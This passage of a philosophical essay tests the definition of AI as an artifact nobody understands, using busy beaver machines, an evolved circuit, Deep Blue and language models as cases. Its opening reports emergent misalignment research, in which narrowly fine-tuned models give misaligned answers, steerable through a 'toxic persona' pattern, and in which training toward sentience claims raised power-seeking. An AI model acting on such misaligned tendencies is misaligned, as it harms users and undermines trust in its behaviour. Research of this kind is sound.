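The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. Each model gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its subject, of which 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively were misaligned. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found much lower rates and questions what such rates mean. After fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned, and crude toilet-humour preferences gave 4.5%. The paper cites another team's rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. Some of the effect may therefore come from almost any unusual fine-tuning, rather than from malicious content in the data.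 That would weaken the claim that the training makes models evil, but not the claim that we don't understand them, since few people would expect training on aesthetic preferences to have this effect either.

Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the model. Giordani argues that the model learns nothing new, and that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training so that older tendencies resurface. However, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This counts against a simple erosion account, though that version had still learned to be helpful and so had some good behaviour to lose. They instead trace the misalignment to an internal pattern they call a "toxic persona", and they can produce or remove the misalignment by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

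*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalise. A single surprise might only have shown that they had not thought about the matter before. To test how well such effects can be predicted, Hunter, Terry and colleagues trained three models to show one of 24 traits at a time, such as power-seeking or cooperation, and recorded how the other traits changed. Training a model to say that it is sentient, for example, often made it more power-seeking. They then asked the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast these changes from a description of the experiment. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results of fine-tuning, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the effects and 0 would be no better than chance.

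Running the same fine-tuning on the other models gave much better forecasts, with a correlation of 0.71. The side effects are therefore fairly regular across models, but so far the best way to identify them is to run the training and observe the results. This is close to the most promising reading of the opacity definition, in which the behaviour follows a rule that nobody can state.

Still, the evidence of opaque behaviour is weaker than the evidence of opaque construction. These experiments deal with unusual training and probing questions. In everyday use, people routinely predict chatbots correctly. Anyone who asks for the capital of France, for example, can expect to read "Paris". The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, says only that how general-purpose models behave is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", whereas the definition requires every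 AI to behave in ways we do not understand.

### Three practical attractions

The opacity definition doesn't depend on a list of techniques, which would soon go out of date. In 1961, Minsky would hardly have given neural networks with little built-in structure a prominent place on such a list. A definition based only on whether we understand the artifact would have covered them without revision, and would also cover whatever method replaces them. If opacity is merely common among AI systems, rather than what defines them, this advantage is smaller. An inspector could still use opacity as a rough first check on unfamiliar software, expecting it to miss some AI systems and wrongly flag some other programs.

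A second attraction is that people don't have to define intelligence. They only have to determine whether anyone can state the rule a system follows or explain how it works, which seems easier. This advantage disappears if opacity is only a common feature of AI systems. To find out how common it is, we would need another definition to identify the AI systems before counting how many are opaque. Mao and Hong had to do this when they listed the abilities of an AI program before discussing its hidden rules.

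The definition also draws attention to opacity, which worries people. Amodei attributes many of the risks of generative AI to it. Developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they cannot see what would cause it. They can filter dangerous information, but they discover ways around the filters only by trying them. Some lenders cannot use these models to assess mortgages because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Opacity also makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient.

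This attraction mostly holds up, because these problems come from the opacity itself and would exist whatever we called the system. It has limits, since a weapon that chooses its own targets would alarm people even if its designers understood every line of its code. But where opacity is the problem, we can regulate it directly. A regulator can require lenders to explain each mortgage decision without first deciding whether the lender's program is an AI.

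## Does the definition pick out the right things?

On the most promising reading of the opacity definition, something is an AI if it is an artifact and we can state neither the rule its outputs follow nor the mechanism that produces them. The definition would be wrong if some artifact like that were not an AI, or if we understood some AI well. Hurricanes and brains are not counterexamples, because nobody made them.

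### Anaesthetics

General anaesthetics are artifacts, because chemists make them on purpose from other materials. Nobody fully knows how they work, even though their history goes back to William Morton's success with ether in 1846 (*Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*) and more than 300 million patients a year now receive one (*Windows to Consciousness*).

Researchers have proposed several theories of how anaesthetics work. The lipid theory, which followed work by Meyer and Overton in 1900, held that they act on the fatty membranes of cells. Later theories focused on proteins in those membranes, and more recent ones on circuits of neurons. *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* argues that each drug is very unlikely to work through only one protein. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reports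 that anaesthesia usually disrupts the coordination of neurons without silencing the whole brain, and that ketamine does this differently from propofol. Researchers know far more than Morton did, but *Perioperative Cerebral Metabolism in Patients Under General Anaesthesia With Sevoflurane or Propofol* still says that how these drugs cause a reversible loss of consciousness is not well understood.

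If "and" is read loosely, so that failing to understand either the behaviour or the construction is enough, propofol is an AI, which is absurd. On the strict reading, which requires both, whether propofol is an AI depends on whether we understand what it does. Anaesthetists know that a suitable dose will make a patient unresponsive and that the patient will wake up later, which looks like a general rule. But Kordas points out that patients who did not respond and remember nothing may still have had experiences, so the rule may miss part of what the drug does.

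A defender of the definition can also reasonably reply that most of what we don't understand about propofol is the brain, which is not an artifact. Chemists know the molecule's structure atom by atom, and the drug does nothing of interest until it reaches a brain. A better counterexample would be an artifact that we don't understand even apart from its effects on natural systems.

### Busy beavers

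Some very small computer programs come closer to meeting the definition. A Turing machine, the imaginary computer that Turing described in 1936, has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a few states. A table lists, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, Turing used these machines to prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

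In 1962 Tibor Radó based a game on this problem, called the busy beaver. One version asks how long a machine with a given number of states can run before it halts, if the tape starts with a 0 in every cell. Machines that run forever don't count. This is the complete program of the five-state winner:

| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
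| **B** | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| **C** | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| **D** | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| **E** | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a 0, so it writes 1, moves right and goes to state B. After four steps there are four 1s in a row. The head then moves back left, and by the seventh step it has erased two of those 1s.

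Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered this machine in 1989 and found that it halts after 47,176,870 steps. They did not know whether another five-state machine ran for longer before halting, and Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved that it was in 2024. Their computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

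Even so, the winning machine itself is not opaque. A laptop can easily run it to the end, and by 1993 mathematicians had found that it amounts to a short calculation. The calculation starts with 0 and replaces each number n with (5n + 18)/3 if n is divisible by 3, or with (5n + 22)/3 if dividing n by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. It stops when the remainder is 2. This gives 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. The fact that remained unproved until 2024 was about all the other five-state machines.

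Nobody knows whether certain six-state machines ever halt. One of them, called Antihydra, in effect starts from the number 8 and repeatedly replaces each even number *x* with 3*x*/2 and each odd number with (3*x* − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. The machine halts only if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues give the probability that it halts as a decimal with more than 224 million zeros after the point, but nobody has proved that it runs forever. We understand Antihydra's mechanism but can't predict its outcome, as with a pair of dice, so it is an AI only on the loose reading.

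Other six-state machines are a bigger problem for the definition. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once. Researchers have translated some of them into arithmetic problems, as they did with Antihydra. For the rest, they have only each machine's table and a simulation of its first ten trillion steps. They cannot state a general rule for what such a machine does in the long run or explain how its table produces that behaviour. The machine therefore satisfies the definition even on the strict reading, but it is plainly not an AI, because it is a six-line program that only manipulates 0s and 1s.

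A neural network's weights determine its outputs exactly, just as the table determines the machine's. So if someone objects that we understand the machine because we have the table, which is the rule it follows, they should also accept that having the weights counts as understanding the network.

Somebody who types an undecided machine's table into a computer to see whether the machine halts has produced a program on purpose, so it is an artifact even if nobody designed the machine. Blanchard and colleagues compare the strangest five-state machines to deep-sea life, because people found them by exploring and did not design them. Training also finds weights that nobody designed, so a defender of the definition who excludes the undecided machines because nobody designed them would have to exclude neural networks too.

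### An evolved circuit

Engineers have also built physical devices that they can't fully explain. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit he produced by a form of artificial evolution. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not provide a clock to time the waves, which would have made the task trivial. The circuit occupied a 10 × 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the waves repeated.

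A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones, mostly by splicing pairs of high scorers. It also flipped an average of two or three bits in each new string. None of the original 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best one did it perfectly. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

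Thompson then looked for the parts of the circuit that mattered by holding as many cells as possible at a constant value without harming its performance. There were only 32 cells he could not hold constant. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so they must have affected the other cells in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson held that cell constant.

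Human designers avoid such puzzles by dividing a circuit into parts that they can understand separately and limiting how the parts interact. Thompson's program imposed no such limits. It scored each circuit only by its output, much as a training program scores a network only by its error. The circuit therefore came to depend on accidental features of its surroundings. It worked across the temperature range of about 10 °C to which the chip had been exposed during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb and when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

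Thompson's circuit is a borderline case. He could only guess how some of the cells affected the rest, but he could describe the circuit's behaviour well. At its usual temperature, it gave a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, with a gradual change in between. If that description counts as a general rule, the circuit is not an AI under the strict reading.

It is also unclear whether Thompson's circuit should count as an AI. AI researchers have long used evolutionary methods like his, and he saw the task as a first step towards pattern recognition. But a simple filter made of a resistor and a capacitor could help separate the same two tones, and nobody would call that an AI. People who judge a system by how it came about may want to include the circuit, while people who judge it by what it does probably won't. While they disagree, we can't use the circuit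 to settle much about the definition.

AI systems now help to make artifacts we do not understand, too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. We therefore know that the hypothesis is true but not why. The proof's length makes it hard to understand but does not make it an AI. However, a defender of the definition can fairly reply that the proof isn't a counterexample, because it does not turn inputs into outputs and so has no behaviour that we could fail to understand.

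### Tic-tac-toe

The claim that every AI is opaque faces simpler counterexamples. A program can play perfect tic-tac-toe by minimax, a method that assumes that both players will always choose the move that is best for them. It scores a win for X as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for O as −1, and follows every possible continuation to the end of the game. Where it is X's turn, it takes the highest score among the available moves, and where it is O's turn, it takes the lowest. Suppose that X is to move in this position:

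| X | O | X |
|---|---|---|
| **O** | | **O** |
| | **X** | |

O is threatening to complete the middle row. X can play in the centre or in either of the bottom corners.

| X's move | O's reply | What happens next | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Bottom left | X plays bottom right and completes a diagonal | +1 |
| Centre | Bottom right | X plays bottom left and completes a diagonal | +1 |
| Bottom left | Centre | O has completed the middle row | −1 |
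| Bottom left | Bottom right | X plays the centre and completes a diagonal | +1 |
| Bottom right | Centre | O has completed the middle row | −1 |
| Bottom right | Bottom left | X plays the centre and completes a diagonal | +1 |

O will pick the reply with the lowest score, so the centre is worth +1 to X and each corner −1. The program plays in the centre and wins whatever O does. Anyone can predict its move by hand, explain it and state the general rule behind it.

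It is a separate question whether such a program is an AI. Aalto University's online course chapter *Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes a tic-tac-toe player that follows five fixed instructions. It asks students whether they would think the player showed artificial intelligence if they did not know the instructions. A student who answers yes agrees with the opacity definition, at least about this case. The chapter also asks whether calling the player an AI would mean calling a thermostat one too. A defender of the definition could reasonably reply that tic-tac-toe is too easy to count.

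### Expert systems and Deep Blue

Expert systems are harder to dismiss. Their developers collect the knowledge of specialists and write it down as rules, which the program applies to new cases. In a made-up medical example, one rule might be to suspect a bacterial infection if a patient has a fever and a high white cell count, and another to order a blood culture for any suspected bacterial infection. For a patient with both signs, the program applies the first rule, then the second, and recommends the test. Its developers can trace the recommendation back through both rules to the specialists who supplied them. A real system may have so many rules that they sometimes combine in unexpected ways, but the developers can still trace each conclusion. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the definition in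 the EU's AI Act, give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI.

Deep Blue, the best-known case, used minimax like the tic-tac-toe program, but most chess positions are too complicated for a computer to follow every line to the end of the game. If each position offered 20 legal moves, looking three moves ahead would mean examining 8,000 positions, and looking seven ahead would mean examining 1.28 billion. Chess programs therefore stop at some depth and use a formula called an evaluation function to estimate how good each position is.

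Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, describe its search and evaluation function at length in *Deep Blue* (2001). The version that beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997 had 480 specialised chess chips. In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could search about twelve moves ahead along every line, counting each player's moves separately. It searched much further along lines where one side had few reasonable replies.

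The evaluation function added up values for about 8,000 features of a position, such as a particular piece on a particular square or the safety of a king. The designers said in slides for a talk at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, that they aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books. For example, a rook is usually stronger when no pawn blocks its column, so the team gave it a bonus for an open column. The rook got about half of this bonus if the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn, since the capture would take it off the column. Campbell and colleagues report that this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

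The engineers therefore had a reason for this number, whereas no one can give a reason for a typical weight in a neural network. They also set most of the other values by hand. Using an automated tool, they found that their values for pawns sheltering a king were too low, and they raised them before the match. Even when a computer helped them choose a number, they knew what it measured.

They still could not foresee each move. At 126 million positions a second, the machine could search about 23 billion in three minutes, which would take a person more than 700 years at one position a second. Its search also varied, because small differences in timing affected how it divided the work among its processors, and this made it harder to debug.

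However, people can understand a machine without being able to predict its moves. Deep Blue's makers could not predict its moves because people calculate slowly. But they could state its general rule, which was to play the move that scored best after the search, and could say what each part contributed to that score. By contrast, people can often predict a chatbot's answers without knowing how it produces them.

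An engineer who could do any amount of arithmetic instantly could predict Deep Blue's moves, at least apart from the effects of timing, and would then have nothing important left to learn about how it played. The same engineer could calculate the probability of each possible next word from a language model, but would still not know what the weights represented or what method the network used.

Campbell and colleagues understood Deep Blue well enough to diagnose its weaknesses after it lost to Kasparov in 1996, redesign its evaluation function and win the rematch. They understood it less completely than a programmer understands a tic-tac-toe player, because nobody can keep 8,000 interacting features in mind, and they admit that balancing so many was difficult. But if Deep Blue was an AI, it can't have been because its makers did not understand it.

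### Language models

People today regard large language models as the leading examples of AI. Whether the opacity definition, which leaves out Deep Blue, includes them depends on what "construction" means. The makers of a language model know how they made it. They collect a large amount of text and train a network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, the training program can give the network the first five words of "The cat sat on the mat" and compare its prediction with "mat", so nobody has to label the example. Later the makers usually train the model further, for instance on examples of helpful replies.

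If "construction" means this process, the makers understand it. On the strict reading, a language model is then not an AI, even if we do not understand its behaviour, so the definition excludes the systems that made it seem attractive.

A defender might reply that the makers do not understand the process, because they can't explain how the weights develop during training, as Stein and Raidl argue. This is a fair point, but it shifts the question from what the makers did to why that produced this particular mechanism. It is simpler to take "construction" to mean the mechanism. Language models then count as AI, but so do the undecided six-state machines. The table shows what the people who make or study each kind of system know about it.

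| | How people made or found it | Mechanism | General rule for its behaviour | Usually called AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propofol** | Known | Partly known | Mostly known | No |
| **Undecided six-state machine** | Known | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| **Thompson's circuit** | Known | Mostly unknown | Known | Unclear |
| **Medical expert system** | Known | Known | Known | Yes |
| **Deep Blue** | Known | Known | Known | Yes |
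| **Language model** | Known | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown | Yes |

We understand an undecided machine no better than a language model, and perhaps less well. So no definition based only on our ignorance, of any kind, can include the language model and leave out the undecided machine. A defender has to add a condition about something other than our ignorance or change the last column.

### Repairing the definition

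The simplest change would be to replace "artifact" with "computer program". This excludes propofol and changes nothing else, since somebody can write any of the undecided machines as a program in a few minutes.

A more promising definition is that an AI is an artifact that we do not understand and that performs tasks needing intelligence. The added requirement excludes propofol and the undecided machines. Deep Blue and expert systems are still left out, because adding a requirement can't bring in anything the original definition excluded.

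The new clause also settles many cases without the opacity requirement. The Aalto course quotes Minsky, who defined AI research as aiming to build machines for tasks that would take intelligence if people did them. This standard alone includes language models and excludes propofol and the undecided machines. Adding opacity changes the result only for machines that we understand. It correctly excludes pocket calculators, which do sums that take some intelligence in a person, although according to the course people once considered even calculators a form of AI. But it also wrongly excludes Deep Blue and expert systems, the cases that refuted the original definition.

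Somebody would also have to decide which tasks need intelligence. The opacity definition was appealing partly because it avoided this question. A defender could try to avoid it again by using Minsky's later remark that "intelligence" is our name for the mental processes we don't yet understand, but then the new clause would mostly repeat the old one.

Another repair is to require only one kind of opacity. If an AI only has to have a mechanism that we can't explain, Deep Blue is still not an AI, because its makers could explain how it worked. If it only has to produce outputs that we can't predict, Deep Blue is an AI, but so are Antihydra and a pair of dice. A pocket calculator is one too, since hardly anyone knows what 48,317 × 90,226 is before pressing the equals key. Almost any useful program would qualify, because, as Turing remarked, people who had already worked out all of a computer's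 results would hardly need the computer. This version would still exclude the tic-tac-toe player and a small expert system, because they are easy to predict. Adding the clause about intelligence would exclude the dice and Antihydra, but not the calculator.

A defender could also accept these results and deny that the old programs were ever AI. The Aalto course says few people now think of chess engines as "real" AI. The European Commission's guidelines discuss a chess program that uses minimax and an evaluation function among the systems outside the legal definition, and this is a fair description of Deep Blue.

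However, the Commission excludes such programs for a different reason. Its guidelines say that these programs apply predefined rules without learning from data, and may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn from experience. The guidelines do not say that a program stops being an AI when people understand it, and they accept expert systems, which people understand at least as well as Deep Blue. They are an imperfect guide to the boundary anyway, because they include search methods among the techniques of AI but exclude a chess program that works by searching. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about the February 2025 version in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

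Denying that the old programs were AI also implies that for decades most AI researchers were working on something else. Minsky's 1961 survey was largely about programs that people had designed by hand, and Weizenbaum could explain every reply that ELIZA gave. In 1990 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a paper by members of the Deep Blue team on a search technique they later used in the machine.

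Denying that Deep Blue was an AI would also make the definition impossible to refute. If the only reason for the denial is that we understand Deep Blue, then no AI that we understand could count as a counterexample. The same reasoning would exclude a small trained network that researchers have fully explained, even though it learned in much the same way as the networks that nobody can explain. A defender could look for an independent reason, such as that Deep Blue did not learn chess from experience. But that would make learning the test for AI, and the defender would have to readmit the small network, which did learn.

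## Whose understanding counts, and what happens when it improves?

When researchers publish a full explanation of a small trained network that nobody understood a year earlier, they understand it but most other people still don't. Whether the network meets the opacity definition therefore depends on whose understanding counts, and at what time. The phrase "we do not understand" doesn't specify either, just as "it is raining" doesn't specify where or when.

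### A person and a time

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys specified both whose knowledge counts and when. On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) This condition is easy to meet because one unknown element is enough. People may also disagree about which elements are relevant. One mathematician may think a step in a proof is an important part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to write down.

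Humphreys also defined a stronger notion. A process is essentially opaque to X if X could not know all of its relevant elements, given the kind of being X is. This definition is still relative to an agent but no longer to a time, so a process could be essentially opaque to humans and transparent to a creature with a far better memory. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, whose calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can follow them in practice.

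Essential opacity would make a poor test for AI. Meteorologists understand the equations in a weather simulation, but nobody could check every calculation it performs. If each calculation is a relevant element, the simulation is essentially opaque to us, and so is Deep Blue. If only the general rule and the mechanism are relevant, neither is essentially opaque. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person, and usually a time, but we still have to decide what that person must know.

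Opacity can also disappear. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss compared an ordinary pendulum, whose equations are manageable, with a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and a computer has to solve the equations numerically. They argued that if mathematicians invented new functions that solved the harder equations, the model would still relate to the world as it did before. Humphreys replied that the opacity would be gone, though both sides could agree that the pendulum would swing as before.

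He regarded the opacity of computer simulations as new in science. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that people recognised opaque processes in nature, psychology and society long before computers. People long used "sympathy", for example, to name a hidden mechanism whose start and end anyone could see. Many of our own brain processes are hidden from us too. The word "artifact" excludes brains from the opacity definition, but a person can be as ignorant about a brain as about a neural network.

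### Reasons for not understanding

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a program secret, a person may lack the technical skill to read it, or the program may use machine learning on such a scale that even skilled readers with full access cannot understand it.

A bank might decide on loans by adding up points for income, savings and past debts. If it keeps its table of points secret, customers cannot know why it turned them down. If it publishes the table as computer code, most customers still won't know, because they can't read code. If it replaces the table with a large neural network, even its own programmers won't know. A court could order the bank to publish the table, and a programming course could teach customers to read the code, but neither step would explain the network's decisions. *On Epistemic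 Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that Burrell never defines opacity itself. The paper treats the kind that comes from machine learning as a variant of Humphreys's notion.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, also distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when only the users are ignorant, as with the bank's secret table. It is standard, or "black box", when the experts do not know either, and deep when even the experts could not possibly remove it.

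Müller's main example of deep opacity is whether a set of data is anonymous. Even in a list without names, a rare nationality could identify someone. Somebody may later combine the list with other data or invent a better way of analysing it, and nobody can know today what that will reveal. Here the experts don't know what the data contain, which is different from not knowing how a program works. Müller thinks that all big data analytics has this problem, whether or not it involves AI. He describes shallow opacity as common to many uses of data and standard opacity as specific to machine learning. So if any of the three kinds distinguishes AI, it is standard opacity, and even that would distinguish only one method of AI.

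### Four candidates for "we"

"We" could mean a system's users, its makers, the best experts or any possible human. The table applies each meaning to three artifacts, using the most promising reading of the definition, which is about the general rule and the mechanism. The chess program is hand-coded, like Deep Blue.

| "We" means | Pocket calculator | Chess program | Current language model | What goes wrong |
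|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Not an AI | AI | AI | Secrecy can turn simple software into AI |
| **Makers** | Not an AI | Not an AI | AI | Deep Blue is not an AI, and forgetting can turn a program into one |
| **Best experts** | Not an AI | Not an AI | AI, for now | Deep Blue is not an AI, and research can change the answer |
| **Any possible human** | Not an AI | Not an AI | Unknown | Nobody can tell whether the leading examples of AI are AI |

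The first row looks best because it agrees with what most people would say about all three artifacts. People who use a calculator know that it does arithmetic, but most people who play against a chess program cannot say how it chooses its moves. (They could say that it tries to win, but if that counts as knowing the rule, so does saying that a chatbot tries to be helpful.) However, the bank's secret table of points would also be an AI to customers, even if it were very short, until somebody leaked it. Users also know different things, so the chess program would be an AI to most of its opponents but not to one who had helped write it.

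If "we" means the makers, leaking the table makes no difference, because the bank already knows what is in it. But Deep Blue is then not an AI, because the makers of a hand-written chess program know how it works. A program can also become an AI when its makers forget how it works. For example, an insurance company may still use a program for setting premiums after everyone who wrote it has retired and forgotten the details. And if a hobbyist copies a chess program line by line from a magazine without understanding it, the copy is an AI even though the original is not.

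If the best experts' understanding is what counts, it wouldn't matter that the insurance program's makers have forgotten how it works, because the experts could read it. But the experts do not understand a program that none of them has read, and it would be odd if every neglected program were an AI until an expert read it. The answer for language models also depends on when we ask. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can fully review the previous version. The experts may therefore understand last year's models but not this year's, although both work in much the same way.

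On the last reading, AI is any artifact that no human could ever understand, so whether something is AI does not depend on secrecy, forgetting or the date. Nobody knows whether a current language model meets this definition. Proofs that no single procedure can answer certain questions about every program do not settle the matter. If researchers explained today's models in 2036, those models would never have been AI, and everyone who called them AI in 2026 would have been wrong.

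A system described as opaque "in principle" may still become understandable later. Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. But one of the causes they list is that people may not yet know the mathematics or natural laws that govern the system, which they could later discover.

### Ignorance as an explanation

Yudkowsky objected to a related idea long before he and Soares described AI systems as "grown, not crafted". In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he recounts a conversation with a man without technical training who thought neural networks were wonderful. They solve problems, the man said, "and we don't have any idea how they do it!" Yudkowsky replied that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about your state of mind, not about the phenomenon. Not knowing how a network solves a problem therefore cannot make it work better.

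If an engineer learned overnight how a network recognises cats, the network would label every photograph the next morning exactly as it had before. Only the engineer's understanding would have changed, so the engineer's earlier ignorance did not contribute to the network's ability to recognise cats.

Thompson's finished circuit would have worked just as well if he had understood every cell. Nobody had to understand the circuit while it was evolving, and this may have helped the search by leaving the parts free to interact in any way.

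This argument doesn't refute the opacity definition by itself, because the definition includes no claim about why AI systems work. Many useful words are observer-relative, meaning that they are true of a thing only relative to a particular person or group. A coin is foreign only relative to a country, and being foreign doesn't affect its weight. But if "AI" is such a word, then when we learn that a machine is an AI, we learn only that somebody made it and that we do not understand it. We don't learn what it can do, which is usually what people want to know.

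Yudkowsky also warned against what he calls the Mind Projection Fallacy. People who do not know how intelligence works may think it is impenetrable in itself, mistaking a gap in their own knowledge for a fact about intelligence. Anyone who moves from "the best experts do not understand this model" to "no human ever could" without further argument makes the same mistake.

### Building without understanding

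The man had a second argument. He said that intelligence is much too difficult for us to understand, so we need a way to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky listed five popular plans of this sort:

1. Buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become complex enough to be intelligent.
3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts.
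4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Repeat evolution on a computer.

He conceded that the fourth and fifth would eventually work, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. But he thought that people who lack insight tend to have unjustified hopes, and compared them to alchemists, who memorised what acids do without knowing any chemistry. Once scientists had the insight, the work became much easier. In the comments below the essay, however, he praised statistical learning, because its practitioners can often say in abstract terms what kind of regularity an algorithm exploits.

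Some readers doubted that insight would come. One commented that problems need not all be "amenable to insight", and expected AI to involve a lot of parameter tweaking that nobody understood. Another wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and that the record so far was not encouraging for anyone counting on powerful new insights.

The reader who expected parameter tweaking was right. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) recounts that in 2012 three researchers used two graphics cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that decisively beat older methods in an image recognition competition. Since then, the computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.5 each year. The resulting systems work far better than earlier attempts at AI, even though their developers cannot read a tidy set of rules from the weights. The first of Yudkowsky's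 five plans is the closest to this method, and he had not listed it among those that were sure to work.

Researchers could even predict part of this progress without understanding the networks. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found equations that forecast how much better language models would become with more data, more weights or more computing power. Halving the error rate took about a million times as much computing. But people now had good grounds for hope without any insight into the mechanism, a situation Yudkowsky had thought would be rare.

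However, forecasting a model's error rate doesn't let anyone predict how it will behave. Yudkowsky had also told the man that someone who built an AI without understanding it could not predict a good outcome. That warning has held up better. For example, emergent misalignment surprised researchers.

The success of deep learning counts against Yudkowsky's pessimism about building AI without insight, but not against his argument about explanation. Networks work because of their weights, and they would still work if somebody explained them.

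### The AI effect

Under this definition, an artifact stops being an AI once we understand it. People have noticed something similar for decades and call it the AI effect. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field. McCorduck found that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that whenever researchers figure out a piece of AI, "it stops being magical". Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". People usually quote this as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler corrects the wording in his *CV*.

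Brooks described what happens when people understand a machine, but in Tesler's version the machine only has to succeed. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University gave both causes when he told HPCwire (2000) that people stop considering something AI as soon as it works, and that as soon as they understand it, it "becomes its own field".

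The opacity definition gains support only if people stop calling machines AI because they understand them, rather than because the machines succeed. To separate the two causes, we need machines that succeed although nobody can explain them. Language models are like this, and most people still call them AI, which fits Brooks's version. AlphaGo is evidence for the other cause. Krašovec reports that after this trained program beat a top-ranked Go player in 2016, critics denied that it was intelligent, without having explained how its networks worked.

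Krašovec explains such denials differently. Humans experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other. They are sure the machine is not self-aware, and conclude that it is not intelligent. People made the opposite mistake with ELIZA, a simple program they credited with feelings. Krašovec thinks denials have become more common as AI has improved, but gives examples rather than measuring how common either attitude is.

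Denying that a machine is intelligent is also different from denying that it is an AI. Krašovec's article opens with Kate Crawford's remark that "AI is neither artificial nor intelligent". Crawford rejects both halves of the name but still uses it, as do many of the critics in the article, so their denials are weak evidence of what people count as AI.

People can also start calling something AI again. In 2000, HPCwire listed machine learning, along with expert systems and pattern recognition, among the areas that researchers understood so well that "AI purists" no longer saw them as signs of intelligence. Today most people mean machine learning when they say AI. Trained systems have become much harder to understand since 2000, which fits the opacity definition, but they have also become much more capable, and we can't tell from this history which change brought the label back.

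Some critics never changed their standards. *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, treats the feats of computers as evidence of our own progress and still insists that computers do not think. Its argument starts from Lovelace's remark that a machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. This works well for Deep Blue, whose makers knew how to order it to play chess. It is less convincing for a trained network, because nobody knows how to tell a computer, step by step, what a cat looks like.

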